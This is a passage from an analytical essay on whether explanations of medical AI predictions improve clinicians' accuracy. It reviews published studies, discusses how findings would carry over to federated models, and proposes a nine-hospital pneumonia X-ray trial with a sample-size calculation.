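Much of the conflict comes from weak studies. Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60 per cent of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and only eight to be at low risk. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and the median study had ten. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

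They count 23 of 34 studies (68 per cent) as showing a positive effect on clinicians' accuracy. But they include studies that compared explained AI with no AI, and one of the 23 is the neurosurgeon study, where explanations added no significant benefit to the prediction alone. The share of studies in which the explanation itself helped must therefore be lower.

Some studies were designed so that a positive result was likely whether or not the explanations helped. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. Rereading the images could alone have produced much of that gain. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, on diabetic eye disease, six ophthalmologists worked under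 all three conditions, which is the right design, but three of them co-wrote the paper.

Differences between tasks explain part of the variation in results among the better studies. An explanation can make doctors more accurate only by persuading them to accept more correct advice or reject more wrong advice. The neurosurgeons' model was right about 88 per cent of the time, and they reached 87.7 per cent accuracy with its predictions alone, so persuading them further could gain little. The clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study had more room to improve, since their accuracy with the prediction was almost nine percentage points below the model's accuracy on its own test images, but the explanations did not close the gap.

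Less experienced clinicians seem to have more to gain from an accurate model but to be less able to judge its reasons. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who rarely examined moles under magnification did best with the plain prediction and lost the most when they also saw explanations, while those most involved in the field gained from the explanations. In the insulin study, the juniors gained most from the AI with its genuine explanations and lost most from the faulty ones. Both results suggest that novices tend to accept explanations without questioning them. The 2025 melanoma study found no link with experience, but it measured experience by years in the profession, whereas the 2024 study asked how often clinicians used magnification.

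Ud Din and colleagues focus mainly on the type of explanation. They find that heatmaps mostly improve clinicians' opinions of a system, while explanations that use similar cases, counterfactuals or medical concepts more often improve decisions. Their best comparison comes from three studies of prostate MRI. Radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly in the first, found lesions no more accurately with such explanations in the second, and scored scans more accurately with interactive medical concepts in the third. One plausible reason is that comparing cases forces a doctor to think, whereas she can glance at a heatmap.

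This is the most promising explanation for the differences, but the evidence is still weak. The largest study in favour of counterfactuals had 118 non-expert participants. Both melanoma studies used medical concepts, but only one found a gain. Adding detail did not help in a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians. Each addition to the display, from a confidence score to the tumour's location, made it harder to understand, and accuracy fell.

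Results may differ in clinical practice. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies done in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a model's chest X-ray predictions with heatmaps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In another, at three centres, diagnosis improved significantly.

### What would carry over to a federated model

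Clinicians who over-rely on a model trained at one hospital would probably over-rely on a federated model too, because a heatmap doesn't show how many hospitals trained the model. Hospitals should therefore assume that explanations will raise clinicians' trust whether or not that trust is warranted.

The size of the benefit would not carry over, because it depends on how often the model is right at her hospital, and this can differ widely between sites in a federation. If a joint model is right 80 per cent of the time in Vienna but much less often at a small clinic with unusual patients, the same explanation could improve doctors' decisions in Vienna and worsen them at the clinic, as the two accuracy columns in the table on trust show.

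If a trial tests the explanations of a model trained on pooled data, its results may not apply to a federated model, especially for scans, where the two models' explanations may differ widely. If hospitals adapt their own copies of the federated model, researchers also have to record which version each doctor saw in a trial.

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations pointed to the wrong part of the image, and clinicians missed it. Explanations of a joint model could give even less warning of a fault. In the emoji experiment by Naumova and colleagues, the joint model was nearly useless, but its prototypes still looked right, so even an attentive doctor would have found nothing wrong with them.

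### A trial that would settle it

Suppose six hospitals have trained a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and three hospitals that took no part in the training join them for a trial. Each of the nine recruits 32 clinicians, 288 in all, with a mix of seniority. Each clinician reads 40 cases with known diagnoses, ten in each of four arms:

| Arm | What the clinician sees | What it is for |
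|---|---|---|
| No AI | The X-ray and a short history | Baseline |
| Prediction only | The same, with the model's answer | Measures the prediction |
| Real explanation | The same, with the answer and its heatmap | Measures the explanation, by comparison with "prediction only" |
| Borrowed explanation | The same, with the answer and another patient's heatmap | Shows whether the heatmap's content matters |

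No clinician sees a case twice, so no arm benefits from a second look. The cases rotate between arms across clinicians, so each case appears equally often in every arm, and the order of cases is random.

In each arm, the model should be wrong in three of the ten cases, and some of these errors should come from a fault that the researchers have planted in one hospital's training data. A hospital would not accept such a high error rate, but a lower one would produce too few errors to study. The researchers can then estimate the effect at each hospital by putting its true error rate into the formula above. They should use only past cases, so that no patient is at risk, and tell the clinicians about the errors afterwards.

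The main outcomes should be accuracy and how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The trial should also record reading time, and how confident clinicians are when they are right and when they are wrong. It should count missed pneumonia and needless antibiotics separately because they harm patients differently.

To detect a difference $d$ between two arms when accuracy is about $p$, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of success, each arm needs roughly

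$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

readings. For $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.03$, that is about 2,790, and 288 clinicians with ten cases per arm give 2,880. Only 864 of these involve wrong advice, which is enough to detect a change of about seven points in how often clinicians follow it. The real number would depend on how alike one clinician's readings are and how much the cases vary in difficulty, which a pilot could measure.

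The hospitals should agree beforehand how they will act on each result. If the real explanation beats the prediction alone and clinicians follow wrong advice no more often, the hospitals should show it. If it does no better than the borrowed one, they should leave it out and save clinicians the reading time. If clinicians become more accurate but also follow wrong advice more often, the hospitals could show the explanation only where local tests have found the model accurate, and look for a better type of explanation.

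This design measures whether a federated model's explanations help, but not whether pooled training would have produced more helpful ones. To test that, the researchers would need a matching model trained on pooled data. Hospitals that can't share records could train it on public X-ray collections. Detecting a three-point difference between the effects of the two models' explanations would take about four times as many readings as detecting a three-point effect from one model's explanations. It would be cheaper to compare the explanations by computer first and recruit clinicians only if the explanations differ.

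The last stage should be a trial on hospital wards. Each hospital could randomly assign some wards to see predictions with explanations and others to see predictions alone, and run the trial until the novelty wears off. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured effects on patients or followed clinicians over time. The trial could count delayed treatments, unnecessary antibiotics and how often staff open the explanations. Whenever the federation retrains the model, a smaller group of clinicians should repeat the test on new cases before the new version replaces the old one.
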